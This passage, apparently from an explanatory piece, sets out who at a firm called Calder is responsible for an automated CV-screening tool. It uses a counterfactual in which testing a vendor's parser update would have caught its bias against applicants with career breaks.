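| Head of recruitment, as named owner | Using the tool for a vacancy, setting the cut-off and acting on warnings | The data scientist's reports, the power to change or stop the tool, and targets that reward more than speed |
| HR officer | Checking her sample with reasonable care and reporting anything odd | Expertise, time, reasons for each rank, power to restore candidates, a route to escalate and protection |
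| Hiring managers | Their own interview decisions and reporting strange shortlists | A shortlist that doesn't mark which candidates the HR officer restored |
| HR director | Staffing, training and protecting reviewers, and answering rejected applicants | Reports that reach her directly from the data scientist and the HR officer |

The HR director would also be the only person who could lift a suspension. The head of recruitment would still manage the tool from day to day, but he couldn't switch it back on, even if vacancies were overdue. Calder itself would remain liable to applicants for unlawful discrimination, whatever is in the table.

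Under this arrangement, the vendor would have told Calder about the parser update a month before it took effect. The data scientist would have run the new version on the last 2,500 applications and found that people with career breaks passed much less often than others. Calder would have kept the old parser while the vendor worked on the problem. When the planner applied in May, her application would have cleared the cut-off.

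If something still went wrong, Calder could work out who was responsible. If the vendor had changed the parser without notice, it would have broken its agreement. The data scientist would be at fault for skipping the test despite having the hours and the old applications. If the HR director had lifted the suspension to fill the vacancies, she would have to justify that to the board.

The HR officer could also be at fault. Suppose her sample had included the planner's application, and the screen had shown the career break as the reason for the low rank. If she had the training and time to judge the application, and could have reversed the rejection without getting into trouble, Calder could fairly criticise her for letting it stand.
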